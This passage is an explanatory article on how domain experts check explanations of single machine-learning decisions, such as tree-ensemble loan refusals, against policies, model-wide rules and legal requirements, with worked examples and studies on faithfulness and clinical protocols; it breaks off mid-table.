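# How domain experts check explanations of single model decisions against general rules

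## Single decisions, decision paths and general rules

Banks, insurers and hospitals use machine-learning models to score loan applications, flag suspicious claims and estimate patients' risks. These models learn from past cases and often output only a label or a number for a new case. An instance-level explanation, also called a local explanation, states why the model gave that output for that case. The people who have to act on it are often domain experts, such as loan officers, doctors or fraud investigators, who know the model's field but may not know any machine learning. Before relying on the stated reason, they can compare it with general rules, such as the lending policy or the clinical guideline, and with how the model treats other cases.

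Models built from decision trees are convenient for studying how explanations of single decisions compare with general rules, because the models already work by rules. They are also common. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting models, which add up the outputs of many trees, made up 32% of all reported uses of AI. Transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, came second with 10%. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted models, often with an explanation method added afterwards, as the standard choice for lenders that want a highly accurate scorecard. That may change, since newer models pretrained on large collections of other tables had the best average results in the paper's benchmark.

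### Trees, paths and votes

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The first test, at the root, compares one input with a threshold, for instance by checking whether salary exceeds 20,000. The result determines the next test, and so on until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the output. The conditions a case meets from root to leaf form its decision path, which reads as an if-then rule. *LionForests* (2019), which presents a method for explaining such models, writes one path as "if f1 ≤ 0.45 and f3 > 0.9 then Decision A".

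A single small decision tree needs little further explanation. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) illustrates this with a six-leaf tree that sorts patients into high and low risk. The local explanation is one patient's path, highlighted in the diagram, and the global explanation is the list of all the tree's rules.

A tree ensemble combines many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and casts one vote, and the majority decides. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, with each concentrating on the cases its predecessors got wrong. In the variant called AdaBoost, better trees also count for more in the vote. Ensembles usually predict better than single trees but are much harder to read. Each case ends in exactly one leaf per tree, so a model with K trees yields K rules for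 a single case, as *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) points out. No single one of these rules is the reason for the decision. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) distinguishes trees from forests on this basis, since a tree supplies a direct reason for its output and a forest does not, because its output comes from a count of votes.

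The number of decision paths grows quickly as a forest gains trees. In *VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022), a forest of 7 trees trained on 1,000 loan applications contained 589 decision paths, and one of 18 trees contained 1,483. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) examined a fraud model at a Dutch insurer that combined 100 forests of 500 trees each.

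An invented lender keeps matters small enough to check by hand. Its written policy is to approve any applicant who has no recent default and whose instalments would take at most 35% of income. Its model has three trees with equal votes:

- Tree A rejects anyone with a recent default. It also rejects anyone who has been in their job for under two years, and approves the rest.
- Tree B tests employment first. Applicants with under two years in their job face rejection if instalments exceed 20% of income; for everyone else the limit is 35%.
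- Tree C rejects for a recent default or for instalments above 35%, and otherwise approves.

An applicant has no recent default, instalments at 28% of income and one year in the job. Tree A rejects the application through the path "no recent default, employment under two years". Tree B rejects it through the path "employment under two years, instalments above 20%". Tree C approves it. The model rejects the application by two votes to one, and the loan officer's tool shows employment under two years as the reason.

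### Ways of stating the reason

That reason is a shortened rule. A tool could also display one full path, or merge several. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) select the best of the trees that voted for the winning outcome, using criteria such as accuracy and path length, and pool the conditions on their paths. Pooling Trees A and B gives "no recent default, employment under two years, instalments above 20%". They note that the pooled list is not an actual path in any tree. Other methods, such as LIME and Anchors, construct a simple description of the model's behaviour after the fact.

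A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recommended drug dose, where age scores +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. One way to get such scores from decision trees, which Collaris and colleagues used for the insurer, is to follow a case's path down each tree. If 30% of the training cases at one point in the tree are fraudulent and 50% at the next, the input tested between them receives +0.20. The method adds up these changes for each input within a tree, then averages the totals over all the trees in the forest.

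Shapley values, which 64% of firms in the UK survey reported using, explain a decision by comparing it with a baseline. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a version that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit denials. This version starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

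In the example of the invented lender, the approved profile has no default, five years in the job and instalments at 15% of income. It receives no votes to reject, while the refused applicant receives two.

- If employment switches first, it adds one vote (Tree A), and instalments then add the other (Tree B).
- If instalments switch first, they add nothing, and employment then adds both.

On average, employment scores 1.5 votes, instalments 0.5 and default 0. These scores depend on the chosen profile. If the approved applicant's instalments had been 25%, employment would have scored the full 2 votes and instalments 0. Readers can't see this from a bar chart of the scores unless the tool also displays the profile.

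A counterfactual explanation names a change to the case that would reverse the output. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, compute such explanations by searching for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Christoph Molnar notes in *Human-friendly Explanations*, part of his textbook, that someone refused a loan wants to know which factors in the application would need to change. For the invented applicant, either two years in the job or instalments of 20% of income or less would reverse the refusal, but a tool may display only one of these changes.

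### Two meanings of "global rule"

The loan officer now wants to check the stated reason against a general rule, which can mean two things. An external standard is a rule that holds independently of the model, such as a lending policy, a clinical guideline or a statute. A model-wide rule is a general statement of how the model itself decides across many cases. Research on explanation mostly uses "global" for the model-wide kind. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, global methods try to capture a model's overall decision logic, while local methods try to capture a single prediction or its close surroundings. But the usage isn't consistent. In the workflow diagram in *VisRuler*, domain experts compare decisions "to global standards". A banker could easily take this to mean the bank's policy, although elsewhere in that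 article "global" refers to decisions that explain the data set as a whole.

The invented lender's policy, which is the external standard, is to approve applicants with no recent default and instalments of at most 35% of income. Working through the votes gives the model-wide rule, which is the same except that the limit is 20% for applicants who have been in their job for under two years.

Suppose the lender's records hold 1,000 applicants, 200 of them with short employment. Among those 200, the model rejects 90 people whom the policy would approve, and the two agree on everyone else. The policy then has a fidelity of 91%, where fidelity is the share of cases in which a simplified rule set gives the same output as the full model. All 90 mismatches involve people with short employment, even though 91% makes the policy look like a fair summary of the model. In a real forest, the cause might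 be what the literature calls an anomalous rule, which differs from most of the model's other rules and usually covers few cases. Tree B's 20% limit would be an anomalous rule if hundreds of other trees used 35%.

### Conformity, representativeness, faithfulness

An expert who asks whether an explanation is "right" may have any of three questions in mind.

Conformity is agreement between the stated reason and the external standard. It fails here because the policy sets conditions on defaults and instalments, both of which the applicant meets, but none on employment. The officer can establish this from the policy document alone, without knowing anything about trees. This check is close to what Krause and colleagues call semantic validation, in which domain experts check that a model's decisions are plausible given what they know of the problem. The meaning of the failure is less clear. The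 model may have found a real pattern that the policy's writers missed, it may have learned an old habit of the lender's staff, or the tool may have misreported the model.

Representativeness is whether the reason given for one case also holds for the model's other decisions. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have been employed for under two years, and the model rejects 150 of them. The rule "if employment is under two years, reject" then has a coverage of 20% and holds for 75% of the applicants it covers. Allana and colleagues call coverage "support". Their "confidence" resembles the 75% figure, but it compares the rule with the correct outcome instead of the model's output. The 50 exceptions are people with no recent default and instalments of 20% or less. Adding "and instalments are above 20%" to the rule's condition removes every exception but reduces its coverage, say to 140 applicants.

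The 75% rejection rate for applicants with short employment also has to be compared with the rate for those with long employment. If the model rejected 75% of them too, an expert would learn nothing about employment from the rule. If it rejects 160 of the 800 applicants with long employment, or 20%, short employment clearly makes a difference. An expert can't see either rate in a single explanation, and Collaris and colleagues warn that the expert may falsely assume that the behaviour it describes applies beyond that case.

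Other authors use the word "representativeness" differently. Molnar, in *Properties of Explanations*, defines it as the number of cases an explanation covers. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, define it as how similar the explanations for similar cases are.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. To check this, someone has to change the input and run the model again. Comparing the explanation with the policy or the officer's experience is not enough.

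| Application | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted (1 year in job, instalments 28%) | reject | reject | approve | rejected, 2 to 1 |
| Employment changed to 3 years | approve | approve | approve | approved, 3 to 0 |
| Instalments changed to 15% | reject | approve | approve | approved, 2 to 1 |

The same applicant gets the loan with three years in the job, so the decision did depend on employment. But the last row shows that short employment alone was not enough for a rejection; instalments also had to be above 20%. Giving a factor as the reason for a decision can mean that the decision *depends on* the factor or that the factor *suffices* for it. Shanklin and colleagues separate these two claims and discuss a measure for each, both originally devised for text. Let *s* be the share of trees that vote to reject, which is 2/3 for this applicant.

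- Comprehensiveness is the drop in *s* when the named factor goes. With employment at three years *s* falls to 0, so the drop is 2/3, the largest possible.
- Sufficiency is the drop in *s* when only the named factor stays and everything else takes the values of the approved profile. One tree still rejects, so the drop is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, where a fully sufficient reason would score 0.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, neither is correct in general, and the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. An applicant deciding whether to reapply next year needs to know what the decision depends on, while an officer who wants to predict the next rejection needs a reason that is enough on its own to produce one. Meske and colleagues add that leaving out a secondary factor makes an explanation less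 complete but not unfaithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. By that test, "employment under two years" is a faithful but incomplete reason.

### Passing one check and failing another

The applicant's explanation is therefore faithful and holds for three quarters of comparable cases, but it conflicts with the policy. A lender that wants to follow its policy has reason to fix the model but not the tool.

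The opposite pattern is harder to notice. A second applicant has the same file plus a recent default. All three trees reject the application, and the tool reports "recent default" as the reason. This reason conforms to the policy, so an officer would approve it. It is also representative and sufficient, since the model rejects everyone with a recent default. Without the default, however, the model would still reject the applicant, by two trees to one, because of the employment condition. An applicant who waits for the default to lapse and reapplies is therefore refused again, and the officer who reviewed the first refusal never learned that employment counts.

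An explanation can also satisfy a reader without having any connection to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2018 test in which researchers scrambled a model's internal weights. If an explanation method's output stays the same after the scrambling, it explains nothing about the model, however sensible it looks. The paper also uses Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness. Either can occur without the other, and faithfulness comes in degrees. Meske and colleagues use separate criteria for plausibility, fidelity to the model, factual truth and "domain validity", which means agreement with accepted professional knowledge and is therefore close to conformity.

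A faithful explanation describes the model, not the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that produce identical, perfectly accurate outputs, one through a structure that matches the phenomenon and one through a different structure. Each has a faithful explanation, but a scientist who trusts the second model's explanation comes to believe something false about the phenomenon. Likewise, the vote count proves that employment influenced this model, but repayment data is needed to determine whether people in new jobs default more often.

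User studies have covered these questions very unevenly. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare studies in which people assessed explanations from working AI systems. Of these, 25 considered whether the explanation contained what users expected, 11 whether its content was correct by the standards of the field, and three whether it was representative in the review's sense. The review's table lists only one study that checked the stated reasons against the model's own reasoning. The review excluded purely computational tests, so this last figure understates the total work on faithfulness. Still, a clinician's approval in such a study is more likely to be evidence about conformity than about faithfulness.

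### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Legal analysis can establish when a decision-maker owes someone reasons for a single decision and what those reasons must contain, but not whether any tool supplies them. Researchers can test this when they know the correct rule beforehand, because they can then tell when an explanation is wrong. Descriptions of visual tools show which comparisons an expert can make on a screen. Case reports record what experts noticed in real models, but usually cover a handful of experts and one model at a time. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation on people's judgement. Computational measurements give the number of rules needed to reproduce a model's outputs on particular data. Mathematical proofs are more general than any of these because they apply to every model that meets their assumptions, and they can establish how much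 a few explanations could reveal even to an expert who never makes a mistake.

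## Legal analysis: why accountability calls for reasons in single cases

The legal case for instance-level explanations starts from the fact that complaints about automated decisions usually come from one person about one decision. The hypothetical applicant with one year in the job wants to know whether this refusal was proper and, if it wasn't, how to get it changed. Hearing that the lender's model and policy agree on 91% of applicants doesn't help with either question.

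### From a refusal to the rule behind it

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, set out this case in detail. They are a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who asked when US law already makes people explain their decisions. Put in order, their argument runs like this:

1. Someone's decision harms another person. An investor who loses their own savings owes nobody an explanation, but a client whose money the investor lost may have a right to one.
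2. Finding an error would be of some use, because the person could obtain compensation or because later decisions would improve.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error. The decision-maker may have used irrelevant or forbidden information, treated two apparently identical people differently, or had a motive to cheat.
4. A reviewer learns which factors decided the case and compares them with the factors that the governing rule requires, permits or forbids.

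The conditions can be met to different degrees. A weak suspicion can justify a demand for reasons if the injury is serious and easy to put right, and a minor harm can justify one if the suspicion is strong. US courts work in a similar way. To sue, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can redress. The plaintiff must also allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the defendant has to offer an innocent explanation.

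In the invented case, the refusal plainly conflicts with the policy, so a reviewer could spot the problem without an explanation but would still need one to find the cause. The lender may have recorded a default by mistake, or it may use a model that counts something the policy leaves out, such as length of employment. Correcting the file would fix a data error, but it wouldn't change the model, and the next applicant would have the same problem. Many real standards are also vaguer than this policy. When a rule requires only that borrowers be creditworthy, nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the lender followed it.

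Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out the same. Which answer a reviewer needs depends on the rule. In a custody dispute, the judge has to consider the child's interests, so a list of the main factors gives the reviewer much of what they need. If a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, the reviewer needs to know whether it changed the decision. A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but only a comparison of cases would show whether it relied on income to different degrees in apparently similar applications.

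US law requires reasons only for some decisions. A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone is liable whatever its reasons were. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake. Nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. A government agency has to explain a new policy publicly, but a court reviewing a later decision under that policy mostly checks that the agency did not act arbitrarily. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute some of this variation to historical accident. They recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to provide explanations where a human decision-maker would.

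They also consider this technically feasible, because a reviewer can answer all three questions by changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs, without reading its code. They treat the explanation for a case *x* as a small rule that predicts the output for *x* and similar cases. The rule is faithful if it gives the same output as the model for *x* and for small changes to *x*. The rule "employment under two years, reject" passes this test for the invented applicant as long as instalments stay between, say, 25% and 31% of income, but fails at 15%, where the model approves. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count as small.

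Such probing takes preparation. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis after the patient sues, even if people are unreliable about their own reasons. Investigators can reconstruct an AI system's decision only if its operator designed it to keep the necessary data. They also can't find out whether the model has constructed a stand-in for age if nobody recorded applicants' ages. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want companies to be able to collect data on protected characteristics, provided they use it only for testing.

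### Proof that the lender applied the rule it announced

An applicant who receives a reason still has to trust that the lender used the model it describes, and used the same one for everybody. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) look for a way to check this without publishing the model, since publication can expose private data and help tax cheats evade audit software. They want to secure procedural regularity, which a 2016 summary of the paper defines as making decisions under a rule that the decision-maker announced beforehand and applies consistently in all cases.

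The tools come from cryptography. Before taking any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a digital seal that hides the rule but makes any later change to it detectable. After each decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed rule produces the stated outcome from the applicant's data and reveals nothing else about the rule. In a dispute, a court can order the lender to open the seal.

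The proof's usefulness depends on which rule the lender sealed. If it sealed the written policy, it could not prove that the invented refusal followed that policy, because the policy approves that applicant. If it sealed the three-tree model, the proof would succeed, but the applicant would learn only that everyone faces the same unknown rule. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes the broader criticism that technical constraints on a decision process can't guarantee unbiased results, because the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code. Kroll and colleagues present regularity as the basis for investigating questions of bias, not as a way to settle them, since it makes little sense to examine a rule for discrimination if the lender may have used a different one.

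### Rights to an explanation in December 2026

The main source of a right to reasons in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and lawyers disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

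A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found CK not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR lets people check the accuracy of what a company tells them.

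The Vienna court's expert had listed what CK would need: the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these, CK could have compared her case with others.

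The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must therefore be faithful to how the decision was made, not just sound sensible. The court reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest fully automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person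 may see.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A lender's decisions may therefore fall outside it if a loan officer really weighs each application. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further on this point. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes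 systems that assess creditworthiness but, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, excludes those that detect financial fraud.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, an amending law of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postpones the classification rules and most related duties to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in another chapter, so the right may have existed since August, or it may have nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use before then, unless their design later changes significantly. Older guidance doesn't reflect these changes. For example, a consumer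 manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. For now, someone refused credit in the EU has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score. The reasons must concern factors that the lender scored, but under the regulation's official commentary the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the choice of method can change which factors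 rank highest.

"Length of employment" appears on Regulation B's sample form. The invented lender could give a proper notice by ticking that box, even though its policy never mentions employment. The notice supplies the material for a conformity check, but the lender does not have to do the check before sending the notice.

### Justifying a decision by precedent

Besides written rules, lawyers consider how courts decided similar earlier cases. Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma adapted this way of reasoning to machine-learning models in a method called AF-CBA (*a fortiori* case-based argumentation). *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) describes and extends the method. It works from the prediction and a collection of earlier cases with their outcomes, without looking inside the model.

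Every feature has a direction. Higher instalments favour rejection, for example, and more years in a job favour approval. An earlier case *forces* its outcome on a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome on every feature. In symbols, an earlier case with facts *F′* and outcome *s* forces *s* for new facts *F* if *F′* ≤ₛ *F*, where ≤ₛ means "is no stronger for *s* than". Suppose the lender once rejected someone with no recent default, instalments at 25% of income and 18 months in the job. The new applicant has higher instalments (28%) and less time in the job (one year), so the precedent forces a rejection.

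Often no earlier case fits so closely. AF-CBA then constructs an argument between a proponent and an opponent of the prediction. Suppose the closest precedent is a rejected applicant with instalments at 34% and 18 months in the job. The proponent cites this case, and the opponent replies that the new applicant's instalments are lower, which weakens the case for rejection. The proponent answers that the new applicant's shorter employment compensates for this. The opponent can also cite an earlier case with the opposite outcome. AF-CBA shows the user the proponent's winning line of argument as the justification.

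In the original version, the proponent can always win because the rules permit an empty compensation, in which the proponent declares that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that outweighs it. Every prediction, right or wrong, therefore has a justification, so finding one is no evidence that the model was right. Peters and colleagues regard the empty compensation as necessary but somewhat unsatisfactory, and their extension lets experts state what may compensate for what.

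The main example is a model that classifies attacks as terrorism or not. Many casualties count in favour of terrorism and a sophisticated weapon counts against it. An expert might state that casualties outweigh the weapon if there were at least four. A colleague might add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and someone else might overrule that exception when there were 30 or more casualties. In the loan example, the proponent would need a rule that six months less in a job outweighs six percentage points of income. A loan officer who checks the policy won't find that rule. AF-CBA is more useful for checking conformity in this form because it exposes the assumption the justification depends on. Users can still add empty compensations to keep the guarantee that every prediction has a justification, so a reviewer has to check which kind of compensation the argument contains.

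Experts have rarely written such knowledge down in a suitable form, so Peters and colleagues also search for candidates in data. A program learns if-then rules, and feature attributions from the black-box model then indicate which features matter more among the cases each rule covers. They tried this on records from the Global Terrorism Database, with a model that predicts whether an incident was a suicide attack. The procedure found 56 stable rules, which allowed for up to 115,192 distinct statements that some features outweigh others. Stricter settings reduce the number, but an expert could never review a list nearly that long. Because the candidates come partly from the model's own behaviour, one that no expert has endorsed is closer to a model-wide rule than to an external standard, and using it to justify the model's prediction is circular.

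The same caution applies to the precedents, which can come from the training data or from the model's own earlier predictions. Earlier predictions can show only that the model is consistent with itself. Training data shows how the lender's staff decided past applications. If they used to turn away people in new jobs, contrary to the policy, those refusals become precedents for refusing similar applicants.

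### Objections and replies

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), argue that understanding a rule is different from justifying it. A model can be readable and still rely on a relationship that no one can make sense of. People tend to judge by intuition instead, accepting a factor if they can imagine a story that connects it to the outcome and distrusting it if they can't, and either judgment can be wrong. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why they built the model as they did, so that a reviewer can assess the reasons for the rule as well as the rule itself.

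How much this matters depends on the external standard. If the law forbids lenders to use race, and changing only the applicant's race changes the outcome, the reviewer has found a breach. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider that a legally sufficient explanation, and the reviewer doesn't need to know why race predicted anything. If the law only requires lenders to assess creditworthiness, the explanation "employment under two years" leaves open whether people in new jobs default more often. The reviewer can't answer that from the explanation, but might be able to from repayment records. Selbst and Barocas are right about such cases, but without the explanation the reviewer would not have known to look up employment in those records.

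A more awkward problem is that the explanation usually comes from the party whose decision is under review. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, 2022) points out that different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. With no agreed way to tell which is correct, a company can choose the one that suits it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of a firm that screens job applicants with machine learning and wants to look fair. The firm controls both the model and the explanation method, and earlier research has shown that people can manipulate current tools to give the explanations they want.

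The invented lender could give a misleading reason without lying. Suppose it picks a convenient approved applicant as the baseline for the Shapley scores, with one year in the job and instalments at 15%. The refused applicant's file differs from that one only in its instalments, so instalments receive the whole score and employment receives zero. The lender reports "excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason, which seems to conform to the policy because the policy limits instalments. A reader would need to know that the applicant's instalments were at 28%, below the policy's limit of 35%, to notice the problem.

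Most replies to this objection would give an independent party more access. The Court of Justice sends disputed material to an authority or a court, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask policymakers for guidelines to ensure that explanations are faithful to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, who prove that outsiders often can't verify explanations from a realistic number of cases, see a third-party auditor with access to the model as the only solution. The objection has less force for a loan officer inside the company who can change the inputs and run the model again, which applicants and consumer groups generally can't do.

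Even if someone has to examine the model, disclosing or testing all of it does not remove the need to explain single cases. Disclosure alone would not help many people, since few applicants could make sense of the 1,483 decision paths in the 18-tree loan model from *VisRuler*. The Court of Justice also does not accept an algorithm in place of an explanation. Testing is a better alternative. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, for instance when a lender approves more men than women after an analyst has controlled for other factors, but they add that such evidence can't establish whether a particular decision was wrong.

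The invented lender's 1,000 applicants illustrate both points. A test of the whole model would reveal the 90 refusals that conflict with the policy, which no single explanation could do. But those 90 are among 150 refusals of people with short employment, and the policy supports the other 60. Someone who knows only that they are in this group has a 60% chance of a valid complaint, and needs the facts and the reason in their own case to find out whether they have one.

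Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn that a duty to explain everything could burden small companies and push developers towards models that are easy to explain but less accurate. They would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if it let people verify that the system does not discriminate. They see no similar reason to require an explanation of a toaster's decision that the bread is ready.

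## Tests in which the correct rule is known in advance

When a stated reason conflicts with a policy, a reviewer often can't tell whether the model, the explanation tool or the policy is at fault. Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by choosing a domain with a written rule and training a model on cases from that domain. They then check separately how often the model's outputs are correct and whether it relies on the conditions in the rule. A model can produce mostly correct outputs while relying poorly on those conditions.

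### Accurate networks that missed part of the rule

In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, ran a test of this kind with an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe the experiment, repeat it and extend it. A person qualifies for the benefit by meeting all six conditions:

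- They have reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
- They are the patient's spouse.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

These conditions involve 12 inputs, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He trained three small neural networks (models made of layers of simple connected units) on 2,400 artificial cases. The networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly but had not properly learned the age condition or the distance condition.

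The networks could score so well because most of the ineligible people in the data failed several conditions at once, 4.1 on average. Checking only four of the six conditions would still have classified 98.95% of the cases correctly. Bench-Capon then tested the networks on cases in which each ineligible person failed exactly one condition, and accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored about 83%, so the networks had probably not learned even four conditions perfectly.

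Steging and colleagues also tested each of the two troublesome conditions directly. For the age condition, they generated 40,000 cases that met the other five conditions, so only age and gender determined the right answer. The results below are for networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
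| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 cases, ineligible people fail one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, ineligible people fail one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The score of 52.1% on the age condition is lower than the 57.5% that answering "not eligible" every time would have scored. Supplying about twenty times as many ordinary cases helped less than supplying the same number of more informative ones. The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant inputs, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on each condition, even with ordinary training cases.

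A second experiment used a real rule, the part of Dutch tort law that determines when someone must pay for damage they caused. Its ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about a third of those cases, classified roughly 96% or more of all 1,024 correctly. Among other things, the law requires that the act can be attributed to the person who committed it. On the 128 cases that tested this requirement, the networks scored 91–94%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%. When the act could not be attributed to the person, the correct output was 0, but the networks with three hidden layers gave 0.875 on average, so they had largely failed to learn the requirement.

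This kind of test needs no explanation tool and no access to the model's internals, so a loan officer could use it too. To test the invented lender's 35% limit on instalments, the officer would submit applications from people with no recent default and vary everything else. The model would wrongly reject some people with instalments between 20% and 35% of income, but the officer would have to sort these errors by employment to find the cause.

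### Agreement with a clinical protocol

Medical guidelines seldom cover every patient, and they can be wrong about the patients they do cover. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, propose two measures for this situation, one for a model's predictions and one for its explanations. They try both on the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which has records of 768 women and whether each received a diabetes diagnosis within five years. Their protocol consists of two rules drawn from public health guidelines:

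- If body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and blood glucose is at least 126, predict diabetes.
- If BMI is at most 25 and blood glucose is at most 100, predict no diabetes.

The protocol gives no prediction for anyone else, such as a woman with a BMI of 27.

The measure for predictions, relative accuracy, is the share of the protocol's correct predictions that the model also gets right. If *r* is the protocol's prediction for a patient, *ŷ* the model's prediction and *y* the true outcome, then

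relative accuracy = (number of patients with *r* = *y* = *ŷ*) / (number of patients with *r* = *y*).

Take ten invented patients and two models.

| Protocol's prediction | Patients | Model 1 correct | Model 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All patients | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but Model 1 has a relative accuracy of 4/5 (0.8) and Model 2 has 5/5 (1.0). A hospital that switched from the protocol to Model 1 would misjudge one patient whom the protocol judged correctly.

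The second measure, explanation similarity, compares the conditions behind two predictions for the same patient. A program extracts if-then rules from the model, then uses all the cut-offs in the protocol and the extracted rules to divide each input into intervals. Each rule becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every interval the rule allows. If a rule doesn't use an input, all of that input's intervals get a 1.

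Suppose a patient has a BMI of 33 and a glucose level of 150. The protocol predicts diabetes because her BMI is at least 30 and her glucose at least 126. The model's rule predicts diabetes because her glucose is at least 140. If there are no other cut-offs besides the 25 and 100 in the protocol's second rule, the two explanations look like this:

| | BMI up to 25 | BMI 25–30 | BMI over 30 | Glucose up to 100 | Glucose 100–126 | Glucose 126–140 | Glucose over 140 |
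|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

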